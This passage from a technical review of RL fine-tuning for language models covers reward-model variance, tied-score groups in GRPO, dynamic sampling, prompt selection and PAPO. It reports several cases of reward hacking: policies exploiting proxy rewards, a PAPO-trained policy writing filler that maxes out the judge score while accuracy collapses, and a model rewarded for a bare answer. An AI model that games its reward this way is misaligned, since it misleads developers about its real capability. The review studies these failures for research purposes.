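The third theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the starting policy, which a single leaderboard of reward models cannot reflect. Take two very good answers, y₁ and y₂, and two reward models. The first scores y₁ as 1 and everything else as −1, and the second does the same for y₂. A policy that often produces y₁ and gives y₂ a probability of at most 1/T² learns quickly from the first reward model, but takes time at least proportional to T with the second. If the two answers' roles in the policy are swapped, the second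 reward model is the better choice. The theorem compares policies with the same initial expected true reward, so the difference does not come from one policy being better.

*MMR1* (2025), which covers reasoning over text and images, gives a companion result in the opposite direction. Its "Variance–Progress Theorem" gives a lower bound on the expected improvement from REINFORCE that is proportional to the prompt's reward variance. The constant of proportionality also matters. In the two-answer example, the reward rises at a rate of p(1 − p) times the variance, so progress on a rare answer is slower than the variance alone would imply.

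### The experiment with Pythia-2.8B

To test the theory on a language model, Razin and colleagues needed a true reward they could compute, so they used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as a stand-in for human judgment. The policy was the language model Pythia-2.8B after supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 examples. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used 80% to train reward models and the rest for reinforcement learning.

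The researchers trained five reward models that differed only in their preference pairs. The share of prompts with on-policy pairs, in which the starting policy generated both answers, ranged from 0% to 100% across the models. The remaining prompts kept their original off-policy answers from UltraFeedback, which other models had generated. ArmoRM labeled the better answer in every pair.

A sixth reward model was perfectly accurate but flat. The researchers made it by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts, which preserves the order of the answers to each prompt. They then put all the reward models on a common scale, using the mean and standard deviation of each model's scores over 5,000 sampled answers.

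| Reward | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Perfectly accurate but flat | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

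The policy then trained with RLOO for six epochs, using two sampled answers per prompt. An epoch in this software covers half of the prompts, so each run made three full passes. The true reward rose significantly more slowly with the flat reward model than with less accurate ones.

In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward. But with longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. The reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy trained policies poorly and were prone to hacking. Policies trained on accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

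### How far the correlations go

Razin and colleagues also calculated how closely each property of a reward model tracked the gains after one epoch. They repeated the analysis with Pythia-1B, a smaller model, under several conditions. The combined measure in the last column averages reward variance with accuracy on both kinds of pairs.

| Experiment | Variance and gain in training reward | Variance and gain in true reward | On-policy accuracy and gain in true reward | Combined measure and gain in true reward |
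|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.982 | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.941 | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on the reward models' training data | 0.662 | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |
| Pythia-1B, another reward model as the true reward | 0.887 | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, scores normalized differently | 0.936 | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |

Variance correlates strongly with the true reward in the main experiment but more weakly in the repeats, where the correlation is between 0.26 and 0.41. The combined measure correlates more strongly than variance in the repeats, with one exception. This fits the four-answer example, where the rate of gain depends on both agreement and spread. In the exception, the five trained reward models had similar variances, between 0.685 and 0.755, so variance could explain little of the difference in true reward.

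The correlations with the training reward are higher partly because each gain is measured in the units of the reward model that produced it. If two policies change in the same way, the one whose reward model spreads its scores more widely will show the larger gain.

The values of the study's rank correlations imply that each was calculated from only six reward models. In the Pythia-2.8B experiment, variance and on-policy accuracy have a correlation of 0.999 across the five trained models, so those five can't show which property matters. The negative coefficient for on-policy accuracy in the main experiment comes from adding the flat reward model, which has perfect accuracy and the lowest variance by design.

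The main evidence for variance is therefore the flat reward model and the runs with the true reward. The flat model is a fair but unusual demonstration that a perfect ranking is not enough. Nearly all of its variance of 0.111 comes from the half of the prompts whose scores the researchers did not change. It gives almost no signal on the other half, so the test resembles removing those prompts from training. Razin and colleagues report that changing the share of prompts or the factor of 0.001 made little difference to the trends.

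### Four public reward models

For a second set of experiments, Razin and colleagues chose four reward models that other developers had released and that had widely different RewardBench scores. They trained six starting policies with each reward model, for one pass through the prompts. The table shows the gain in true reward. "Instruct" marks policies that Meta, the developer of Llama, had already tuned to follow instructions.

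| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench score* | *90.9* | *88.4* | *74.5* | *65.4* |
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
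| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance and produced the largest gain in training reward for all six policies, but these gains did not carry over to the true reward. With Pythia-2.8B as the policy, RM-Gemma-2B raised the training reward by 0.583, about twice as much as GRM-Llama-3.2-3B did, but the true reward rose by 0.094, compared with 0.167 for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. RM-Gemma-2B's on-policy accuracy was 64%, compared with 74% for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B.

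Variance did not always predict the gain in training reward either. With the same policy, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had a higher variance than GRM-Gemma-2-2B (0.518 versus 0.419) but led to a smaller gain (0.288 versus 0.331).

The best reward model differed between policies, as the third theorem allows. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly the best for Llama-3.2-1B, despite a RewardBench score 16 points below the top. But the best two were practically tied for Pythia-1B, and the differences among all four for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were within the normal variation between runs.

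The researchers repeated the experiment with GRPO for three of the policies. The benefit of using RM-Tulu-V2-8B on Llama-3.2-1B disappeared, and all four reward models gave similar results. The size of the reward gap has almost no influence in these runs because, with two answers per prompt, dividing by the group's standard deviation turns any gap, large or small, into the same pair of advantages.

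### Why multiplying the scores is no cure

In the four-answer example, multiplying the compressed scores by 20 would make them as good as the true reward. Rescaling works less well in real training, for several reasons.

The algorithm estimates the gradient from a few answers, and scaling up the rewards enlarges the sampling noise as much as the signal. It also enlarges the reward model's errors. If two scores differ by 0.01 and incidental wording can shift either by 0.02, multiplying the rewards by 100 produces a difference of 1 and an error of 2.

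Group normalization also divides out much of the change in scale, as does Adam when there is no KL penalty. With a KL penalty, multiplying the rewards by a constant c has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the penalty's coefficient β by c. If c is greater than 1, the policy can move further from the starting model, where the reward model is less reliable.

Multiplying all rewards by one constant affects every prompt equally, as a higher learning rate would, so the half of the prompts with flat rewards in the Pythia experiment would still contribute very little. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that rescaling did not change their results. They leave open whether a more careful method could help, especially with more sampled answers per prompt.

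*ReDit* (2025) goes further with the same theory and proposes adding random noise to discrete rewards to raise their variance, a technique called dithering. The theorem about training time does not justify this on its own, because high variance does not guarantee fast training. Noise that averages to zero and is independent of the answer also leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so any benefit must come from something else, such as how the noise interacts with group normalization.

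### Training reward models for larger gaps

The gap between a reward model's scores for two answers depends partly on how much annotators agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a share q of annotators prefers answer a to answer b, the loss is smallest when a scores log(q / (1 − q)) higher than b. This gap is about 2.2 when nine in ten annotators prefer a and 0.41 when six in ten do. A small gap can therefore accurately reflect disagreement, and widening it would discard that information.

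*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of handling split votes. One reward model learned from the actual vote shares, and the other treated the majority's choice as unanimous. The majority-vote model had wider gaps, as the formula predicts. The two performed similarly in best-of-N selection, but when each served as the reward for PPO training of a model with 1 billion weights, the policy trained on the majority-vote model soon deteriorated, which Fang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking.

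They propose instead to estimate quality and disagreement separately. Their reward model gives each answer a mean score r and a standard deviation s, which expresses how much people's opinions of that answer vary. This uncertainty concerns a single answer and is separate from reward variance. The probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is

Φ((r_a − r_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

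Pairwise votes cannot determine both quantities, because doubling every r and every s leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The method therefore adds two anchors, fixed quality thresholds that divide answers into roughly bad, normal and good. For each answer, the probabilities of exceeding the two thresholds give two equations for the two unknowns. With thresholds at −1 and 1, for example, probabilities of 84% and 16% imply a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, while 98% and 2% imply the same mean and a standard deviation of about 0.5.

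Reward models with anchors stayed stable during PPO and scored higher on RewardBench. With one dataset, accuracy rose from 71.7% for the vote-share model to 82.1% for the best version with anchors. The anchor labels came from an external reward model or from large language models acting as judges, so part of the improvement may come from this extra supervision. Fang and colleagues did not measure the spread of scores across the policy's answers, so it is unclear whether anchors make a reward less flat.

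The evidence for training on the policy's own answers is more direct. In the Pythia-2.8B experiment, replacing all the off-policy pairs with on-policy ones doubled the reward variance from 0.314 to 0.630 and raised on-policy accuracy from 58.7% to 66.0%, but accuracy on other models' answers fell from 76.2% to 63.0%. The effect on variance depends on how different the two kinds of answers are. When the starting policy had already learned to imitate UltraFeedback answers, the same replacement barely changed the variance, from 0.746 to 0.755, but still raised on-policy accuracy from 56.7% to 70.2%.

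Developers can also make the pairs harder to tell apart. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe how NVIDIA built a reward model for its Nemotron reasoning models. They paired good answers from a weaker model with bad answers from a stronger one. To get the bad answers, they gave the stronger model a slightly altered prompt, so its answers were well written but off topic. They argue that the reward model could otherwise tell the answers apart too easily. They also removed pairs that annotators had rated as about equal.

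Another option is an explicit margin, which requires the preferred answer to score higher by at least a set amount. Razin and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. The majority-vote results are a reason for caution, since wider gaps did not make that reward model a better guide for PPO.

A reward model that gives different scores to the answers early in training may stop doing so as the policy improves. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) adapts the training prompts to the current policy so that scores based on a rubric (a list of criteria for each prompt) continue to differ between answers. It also describes DR Tulu, a system that revises the rubrics during training for the same purpose.

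### Benchmark accuracy and policy quality in later work

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA found that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually produced poor policies, but the highest-scoring model did not always produce the best one. They suspect that the benchmark is nearly saturated, because scores above 90 leave little room for meaningful differences, and that resistance to reward hacking matters more at that level.

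They did not measure reward variance, so their observation does not show whether flatness was the cause. When they compared reward models of different sizes, the most accurate one on RewardBench also trained the best policy, as measured by a chat benchmark that adjusts for style. It was the largest, with 72 billion weights, and scored 95.15 on RewardBench. The smallest, with 7 billion weights, scored 91.98, and the policy trained on it raised its reward by writing longer answers.

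*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found a clearer reversal in creative writing. Its reward models were language models that read two stories and named the better one. Some wrote out their reasoning first, and others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating from a separate judge with 32 billion weights. An earlier version of one reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

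Small score gaps cannot explain these results, because the training method, online DPO, uses only which of two answers the judge rates better. Accuracy on a fixed test set can therefore be misleading for other reasons. For example, a judge may become less reliable as the policy's writing changes, which Raychev and colleagues consider possible but did not establish. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and the judge that rated the policies was a verdict-only model from the same family. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two sets of policies, it chose the verdict-only side in 42, close to an even split.

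## Groups in which every answer gets the same score

A reward of 0 or 1 keeps a wide gap between right and wrong answers, but it often gives every answer in a group the same score. GRPO, Dr. GRPO and RLOO then set every advantage in the group to zero, so the computing time spent writing and checking those answers does not help train the policy. On common mathematics datasets, about half of all groups have zero variance in their scores.

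### How often groups tie

If the policy solves a problem with probability p, all G answers in a group are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a zero-variance group is therefore

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate p | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
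| 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 3.8% |

Larger groups help a lot at a success rate of 10%, but much less at 1%. They don't help at all on a problem that the policy never solves.

*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) reports how often groups tied for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 37,970 competition-style mathematics problems. Before training, all eight of the model's attempts failed on 34% of the problems and succeeded on 17%. During training, 62% of groups tied when the model gave 4 answers per problem, 48% with 8, 37% with 16 and 31% with 32. Each doubling removed only about a fifth of the ties, because most ties came from problems that the model almost never or almost always solved.

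The average success rate, 39%, does not show how often all the answers in a group get the same score. If every problem had that success rate, only 2% of groups of eight would tie.

Other measurements are similar or worse. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports zero-variance groups in 58.8% of 16,882 training steps on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, with eight answers per group. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 20% of prompts gave varied rewards when models were trained to call external software tools.

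The true gradient can be nonzero even when every answer in a group gets the same score. At a success rate of 1%, the few groups that contain a success push strongly towards it. With mean-only advantages, the gradient estimate averaged over all groups still equals the true gradient times the constant (G − 1)/G. Ties on such a problem therefore waste computing time and make the updates noisier, but don't change their average direction. The true gradient vanishes only when the success rate p is exactly 0 or 1.

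### What a tied group still does

If training uses a KL penalty, it still applies when every answer in a group gets the same score. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on 190 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. During GRPO training on these problems, the advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the update.

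The penalty has no effect at the start, when the policy and the reference model are identical. In ordinary training, updates from other prompts change the shared weights, and the penalty on a tied prompt then pulls the policy back towards its old answers to that prompt.

*DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, has no KL penalty, so a tied group adds nothing to the gradient but still counts toward the batch average. If half of 128 groups tie, the average gradient is half as large as it would be with 128 mixed groups, and its noise relative to the signal is about 1.4 times as high.

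### Why training uses up its own signal

Successful training turns mixed groups into all-correct ones. When the success rate on a problem rises from 50% to 95%, the chance that all eight answers in a group get the same score rises from 0.8% to 66%. Answers to problems that the policy never solves still all score zero.

*DAPO* reports that the number of prompts whose answers were all correct kept rising during training. In the MATH run that Yu and colleagues analysed, the share of ties rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. Liu, Qian and colleagues found that when a prompt's answers were all correct in one epoch, they were all correct again in the next more than 80% of the time for single requests and more than 90% for longer conversations.

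The share of groups in which every answer gets the same score does not always rise during training. Koyluoglu found that it stayed at about 48% over a run of 1,000 steps with eight problems per step. That run drew only 8,000 problems from a pool of almost 38,000, so the policy seldom saw the same problem twice.

Loss of variety can also cause ties, since a policy that gives nearly the same answer to a prompt every time has a success rate near 0 or 1 on that prompt. DAPO reports that in early experiments with PPO and GRPO, the policy's entropy fell quickly and the answers in some groups became nearly identical.

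Image generators show a similar pattern with continuous scores. In *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models that turn random noise into a picture in small steps. The standard deviation of the reward and the variety of the images fell together during training. The entropy of the individual steps stayed constant because a preset noise schedule determines it, so monitoring that entropy would not have revealed the change. The loss of variety may not have caused the flatter reward, because scores can also converge when all the images improve.

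### Ties on coarse scales

Scores from a judge model or a rubric can also tie if the scale has only a few levels. If an answer receives level k with probability q_k, the chance that G answers all tie is the sum of q_k^G over all the levels. With three equally common levels and eight answers, that chance is only 0.05%. If 95% of answers get the top mark, the chance is at least 66%, regardless of how many lower levels there are. A finer scale therefore helps only if the policy's answers are spread across its levels.

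The following study used a three-level rubric to distinguish between correct answers.

### The PAPO study

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. When the reward depended only on correctness, the share of answers with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 competition problems, peaked at 46.3% at step 750 and fell to 43.0% by step 1,090.

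They then used a language model with 20 billion weights to grade the reasoning. The model received the problem, a reference solution and the answer, and scored the reasoning 0 if it was fatally flawed, 0.5 if it had minor issues and 1 if it was fully correct.

Training on the judge's score alone worked at first, and accuracy reached 44.0% by step 300. Then the answers grew much longer and accuracy stagnated. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the judge's score rose to its maximum of 1. By then the policy was writing memorized filler unrelated to the question. The researchers attribute the failure to the judge giving some long, wrong answers nonzero scores, which group normalization turned into positive advantages.

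Their proposed method, PAPO, calculates two advantages and adds them:

1. The outcome advantage normalizes correctness over the whole group, as in GRPO.
2. The process advantage normalizes the judge's scores over the correct answers only. Wrong answers get zero, and so does a correct answer that is the only one in its group.

If every answer is correct, the outcome advantage is zero, but the process advantage can still favour answers with better reasoning. A wrong answer gains nothing from the judge.

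| Method | Best accuracy on OlympiadBench |
|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.3% |
| Correctness multiplied by the judge's score | 46.7% |
| Two advantages, process scores normalized over all answers | 49.6% |
| PAPO | 51.3% |

With PAPO, about 56% of answers still had a nonzero advantage late in training, compared with 31% without it. PAPO beat the baseline in 28 of 30 comparisons across five base models and six benchmarks.

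The growing share of ties, which the researchers call signal exhaustion, does not fully explain the result. In an all-correct group, the multiplied reward equals the judge's score, and normalizing it gives the same advantages as PAPO. So the multiplied reward also provides a signal in these groups, but it did hardly better than correctness alone. The multiplied reward and PAPO differ in mixed groups, as in this example with four wrong answers and four correct ones.

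| Answer | Advantage with multiplied reward | Advantage with PAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (four answers) | −0.94 | −1.00 |
| Correct, minor issues (one answer) | +0.13 | −0.73 |
| Correct, sound reasoning (three answers) | +1.21 | +1.58 |

PAPO discourages the weaker correct answer, while the multiplied reward slightly encourages it. Part of PAPO's gain may come from this extra incentive to reason well.

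The quality of the extra score matters. When Tan, Yu and colleagues replaced the judge's scores with random ones on three or five levels, the policy did worse than with GRPO, even though the random scores broke the ties. Rewarding length among correct answers raised accuracy to 47.0%, but accuracy later fell to 40.5%. The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 94.6% of the correct answers in a test sample. A larger judge with a five-level rubric raised PAPO's accuracy to 54.7%, but this test changed both the judge and the scale, so it doesn't show how much the finer scale helped.

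### Problems that the model never solves

PAPO has nothing to compare when every answer is wrong. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, four training methods, all starting from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never earned a reward on a graph-search task. The prompt lists the connections in a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes, and the model has to find the path from the centre to a given end point. Only a completely correct path earns a reward.

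- Dr. GRPO got nothing but tied groups.
- VinePPO divides an answer into steps and has the policy finish the answer several times from before and after each step. A step's advantage is the change in the average reward of these continuations. No continuation succeeded, so every change was zero.
- Progress rewards use the same kind of difference, but a separate model, called the prover, writes the continuations. The prover never succeeded either.
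- Best-of-N training aims for at least one success among N answers. When failure is almost certain, it gives failed answers very large negative weights, and the model began to repeat the same characters. A stronger KL penalty prevented this, but the success rate stayed at zero.

The researchers also tried provers that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. About half of the step advantages were nonzero with the first prover, and 60% with the second. The policy still never solved a hard graph, and its answers often degenerated into repetition. The researchers suspect the provers were too different from the policy. A strong prover can recover from a bad step, so its success is weak evidence that the weaker policy should take that step.

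What did work was adding easier graphs to the training set, with no change to Dr. GRPO.

| Graphs added in equal shares | Did the model learn the hard graphs? |
|---|---|
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | Yes |
| 2 branches of 5 nodes | No |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | No |
| All three kinds | Yes |

The starting model could sometimes solve the easier graphs, so their groups contained both successes and failures. But when the easier graphs had only two branches, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering. When they had branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections and never learned to backtrack. In both cases, the average training reward levelled off at about 0.5 because the model solved only the easy half of the mixture.

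Solving graphs with five branches of five nodes requires following a branch to its end, going back, and trying the next, a procedure that also works on the hard graphs. Training on these graphs alone produced the prover that solved 65% of the hard graphs. Once the policy sometimes solves a hard graph, some groups of answers to hard graphs contain different scores, and ordinary training can continue. Progress on one kind of graph helped with the other through the shared weights, the opposite of the interference that Schaul and colleagues described.

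The researchers recommend including every available level of difficulty, since it is hard to know in advance which one will transfer. The model must be able to solve some of the added problems from the start. Supervised fine-tuning on example solutions can also provide the first successes, but the researchers chose to exclude it. The evidence comes from one synthetic task and one small model.

### Discarding and resampling groups

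Easier problems add information because they bring successes that the policy can learn from. Many other remedies only change how training spends its computing time. The best known is dynamic sampling, which *DAPO* introduced:

1. Sample a batch of problems and write 16 answers to each.
2. Discard every group that is all correct or all wrong.
3. Repeat until enough mixed groups are available to fill the batch of 512.
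4. Update the policy on the mixed groups.

Dynamic sampling, the last of five changes made to GRPO, raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model from 42% to 50% on AIME 2024, a competition exam. The gain might be different without the other four changes, and the exam has only 30 problems.

If a share z of groups tie, filling the batch with untied groups takes 1/(1 − z) times as many answers, which is twice as many when half of the groups tie and five times as many when 80% do. The DAPO team argues that training need not become slower overall, because the longest answers usually determine how long generation takes.

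According to the technical report for *Confucius3-Math* (2025), an open model for Chinese school mathematics, dynamic sampling generated up to 3 to 9 times as many answers per batch. Some of the extra answers were in mixed groups that didn't fit in the batch, so the developers saved these groups for the next one. The saved answers came from a slightly older policy, but correcting for this made little difference.

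Without a KL penalty, and if all groups have equal weight, dynamic sampling doesn't change the average direction of the update. The discarded groups would have contributed zero, so replacing them only multiplies the average update by 1/(1 − z), where z is the fraction of groups discarded, and reduces its relative noise. A larger batch with a higher learning rate would have much the same effect, but dynamic sampling keeps the number of mixed groups constant as ties become more common.

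*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises DAPO for discarding hard problems and so favouring those of medium difficulty. Plain GRPO has the same bias, because a group with only wrong answers has no effect whether or not it stays in the batch. Dynamic sampling can also miss uninformative groups if it checks for ties in a shaped score rather than in correctness, which a later section covers.

### Predicting which prompts to skip

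Skipping a prompt before the policy answers it avoids generating answers that would be discarded. The simplest way to do this is to filter the problems once before training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty* gives evidence for this approach. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on all of MATH raised its average score on five benchmarks from 36.1% to 46.7%. Training only on problems it had solved at least once in eight attempts gave 47.6%, and training only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts gave 35.5%.

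A filter applied only once becomes outdated as the policy improves. Koyluoglu cites a study of search agents in which about 20% of queries changed from tied to mixed rewards during training. Some methods therefore update their predictions as training goes on.

GRESO becomes more likely to skip a prompt with each consecutive group in which all the answers get the same score. It needs a history for each prompt, so it cannot help during the first pass through the data, which is a serious limitation if most of the learning happens early. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026) found that the first pass through MATH could account for about 80% of the total gain in models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights.

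Liu, Qian and colleagues use a more cautious rule for tool calling. They skip a prompt only if all its answers were correct in the previous one or two epochs, because later answers to such a prompt are usually all correct too. Prompts that the policy failed to solve remain in training in case it learns to solve them.

Koyluoglu's Thompson-sampled curriculum (TSC) sorts problems into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right, and estimates the current reward standard deviation in each bin. To choose a problem, it draws a random value around each bin's estimate, with more randomness where the estimate is uncertain, and picks from the bin with the highest value. It then uses the new rewards to update that bin's estimate. The table compares TSC with other methods after 250 steps, with eight groups of eight answers per update.

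| Selection method | Accuracy | Tied groups used in training | Answers generated per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.2% | 46% | 64 |
| One-time removal of problems solved 0 or 8 times | 41.2% | 18% | 64 |
| Fixed preference for harder, solvable problems | 41.6% | 19% | 64 |
| TSC | 42.3% | 11% | 64 |
| DAPO | 42.5% | 0% | 137 |

TSC and DAPO reached nearly the same accuracy, but DAPO generated about twice as many answers. Random selection reached 41.4% with a larger batch of 128 answers per step, in groups of eight. DAPO scored 1.1 points higher than that, but the difference may be noise, since the study's standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 0.8 points for a single comparison.

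The counts for TSC and the two fixed methods exclude the first pass, which generates eight answers to each problem. For this pool, that is about 304,000 answers, 19 times as many as the 250-step run itself. Several runs can share the results, but for a single short run, the first pass would outweigh the savings.

Across ten combinations of group size and number of problems per step, the share of ties TSC removed also had almost no correlation with the gain in accuracy. In one setting, TSC removed 55% of the ties and accuracy fell by 1.4 points compared with random selection. In another, it removed 57% and accuracy rose by 2.1 points. TSC did better when each step covered a wider range of difficulty, but increasing that range directly helped much less than this pattern suggested.

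On average across the ten settings, TSC raised the share of problems that the policy solved in all 16 attempts from 14.2% to 15.1%. The share it solved at least once did not rise. Choosing better prompts thus made the policy more reliable on problems it could already solve, but did not help it solve new ones.

Other studies also find that predicting which prompts will give every answer the same score takes less compute than generating the answers and discarding them. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) reports performance comparable to dynamic sampling while generating only 31–34% as many answers. *CERO* (2026) predicts each prompt's reward variance, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the variance observed afterwards. This correlation is between the averages of seven large bins, so predictions for single prompts are probably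 much less accurate.

For agents that act over many steps, *Selective Rollout* (2026) stops a group of attempts partway through if they have all taken the same actions up to a chosen step, on the assumption that they will end with the same reward. Generating the attempts took about 95% of training time in that study's setup, so stopping early could save a lot of time.

### Giving uncertain prompts more answers

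Another approach is to give each prompt a few answers first and then spend the rest of the budget where the rewards differ. VIGOR, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, does this in four rounds:

1. Every prompt gets 2 answers.
2. The half with the highest reward variance gets 4 more.
3. The best half of those gets 8 more.
4. The best half of those gets 16 more.

Each round generates the same number of answers, and together the rounds average the usual 8 answers per prompt. Half of the prompts get only 2 answers, while an eighth get 30.

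Jiang and colleagues compared VIGOR with GRESO and with RL-ZVP, which builds advantages from token entropy. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-4-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.5 | 36.6 | 49.8 | 42.9 |
| GRESO, same number of answers | 28.4 | 36.7 | 49.0 | 41.8 |
| GRESO, about twice as many answers | 30.7 | 37.7 | 50.3 | 43.1 |
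| RL-ZVP | 29.8 | 37.3 | 49.0 | 42.4 |
| VIGOR | 30.1 | 37.9 | 51.0 | 43.4 |

VIGOR's final lead over GRPO is small, between 0.5 and 1.3 points, and each score comes from the checkpoint with the best average. Its larger advantage is that it needs fewer generated answers. On Qwen2.5-3B, the other methods needed 2.3 times as many answers as VIGOR to reach a target accuracy, and VIGOR's generation time per step was close to GRPO's. On a programming benchmark, VIGOR matched GRPO's final result with a third fewer answers and ended 1.7 points higher.

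Two answers are too few to identify hard problems reliably. If the model's success rate on a problem is 10%, the two answers get different scores only 18% of the time, and at 1% only 2% of the time. VIGOR will therefore usually generate no more answers to such problems in that step.

*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) proposes a similar method, Pilot-Commit, which continues only with prompts whose success rate in a small first sample falls within a middle range. The range extends further towards low success rates than towards high ones, because hard problems may soon become informative, while nearly solved ones are becoming less so. According to Koyluoglu, Pilot-Commit reached a target accuracy with 2.3 to 4 times fewer answers than DAPO.

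*Reinforce-Ada* gives hard problems extra attempts instead of dropping them. It samples answers to each prompt in rounds until it has enough correct and incorrect ones or reaches a limit. A first success on a hard problem provides a training signal that a tied group could not. Finding one can take a lot of compute, since a problem with a success rate of 1% takes 100 attempts on average to produce one success.

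Rare successes can also be misleading. In the study of sample difficulty, a model earned the reward on one geometry problem by stating the right number without any reasoning. Training on that problem alone shortened the model's average answer from 511 tokens to 46 and reduced its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, from 65.0% to 48.4%.

### Advantages without reward differences

RL-ZVP keeps tied groups and gives their tokens nonzero advantages based on entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. This is meant to concentrate learning on the points where the policy is choosing between several ways to continue. The method adds almost no computation, because the policy already computes these probabilities when it generates an answer. Jiang and colleagues compared it with GRPO on four models, and it did slightly better on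 two and slightly worse on the other two.

Entropy does not indicate whether an answer is good. The entropy at each position depends only on the text before it, not on the token the policy then samples. An advantage that depends only on this entropy therefore acts like a baseline, and its average effect is zero on a problem that the policy always or never solves.

If the policy solves a problem 95% of the time and all eight answers happen to be correct, however, making these answers more likely does favour success over failure. The useful information comes from their score of 1, which is lost when answers are compared only within the group. Entropy only determines how strongly each token's probability changes.

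*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) adds two other signals. Correct answers earn a bonus for differing from earlier answers to the same problem, as measured by a small text-embedding model. This breaks ties in all-correct groups, but it rewards variety, not better reasoning. If no answer in a group is correct, the method picks a promising beginning from the failed answers for the policy to continue in a later batch. It chooses the beginning with the lowest average token entropy, after smoothing entropy across similar beginnings. Low entropy predicted success only weakly, with a correlation of −0.23 across 600 beginnings.

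On Qwen3-1.7B, the two signals together raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 47.1% with GRPO to 52.0%. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 66.4% to 73.2%. Most of the improvement came from the bonus for variety, which raised average accuracy by 4.0 points when used alone. Restarting from partial answers by itself raised average accuracy by 0.9 points and slightly reduced the share of problems solved at least once. On a second model, the full method raised average accuracy by only 1 point.

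Restarting from a partial answer can add information, because it may produce a success that the original group did not contain. But the policy's success rate on a problem is the average of its success rates over all the partial answers it might write. If that average is exactly zero, every partial answer the policy can write leads to failure, so restarting from one of them cannot help.

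## Noisy scores and the effect of normalizing them

When the scores in a group are nearly the same, the small differences between them may reflect noise instead of quality. GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which makes the resulting advantages as large as those from a group with clear differences in quality.

### Quality plus noise

Suppose the score of answer i is its quality plus an error:

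r_i = f_i + ε_i.

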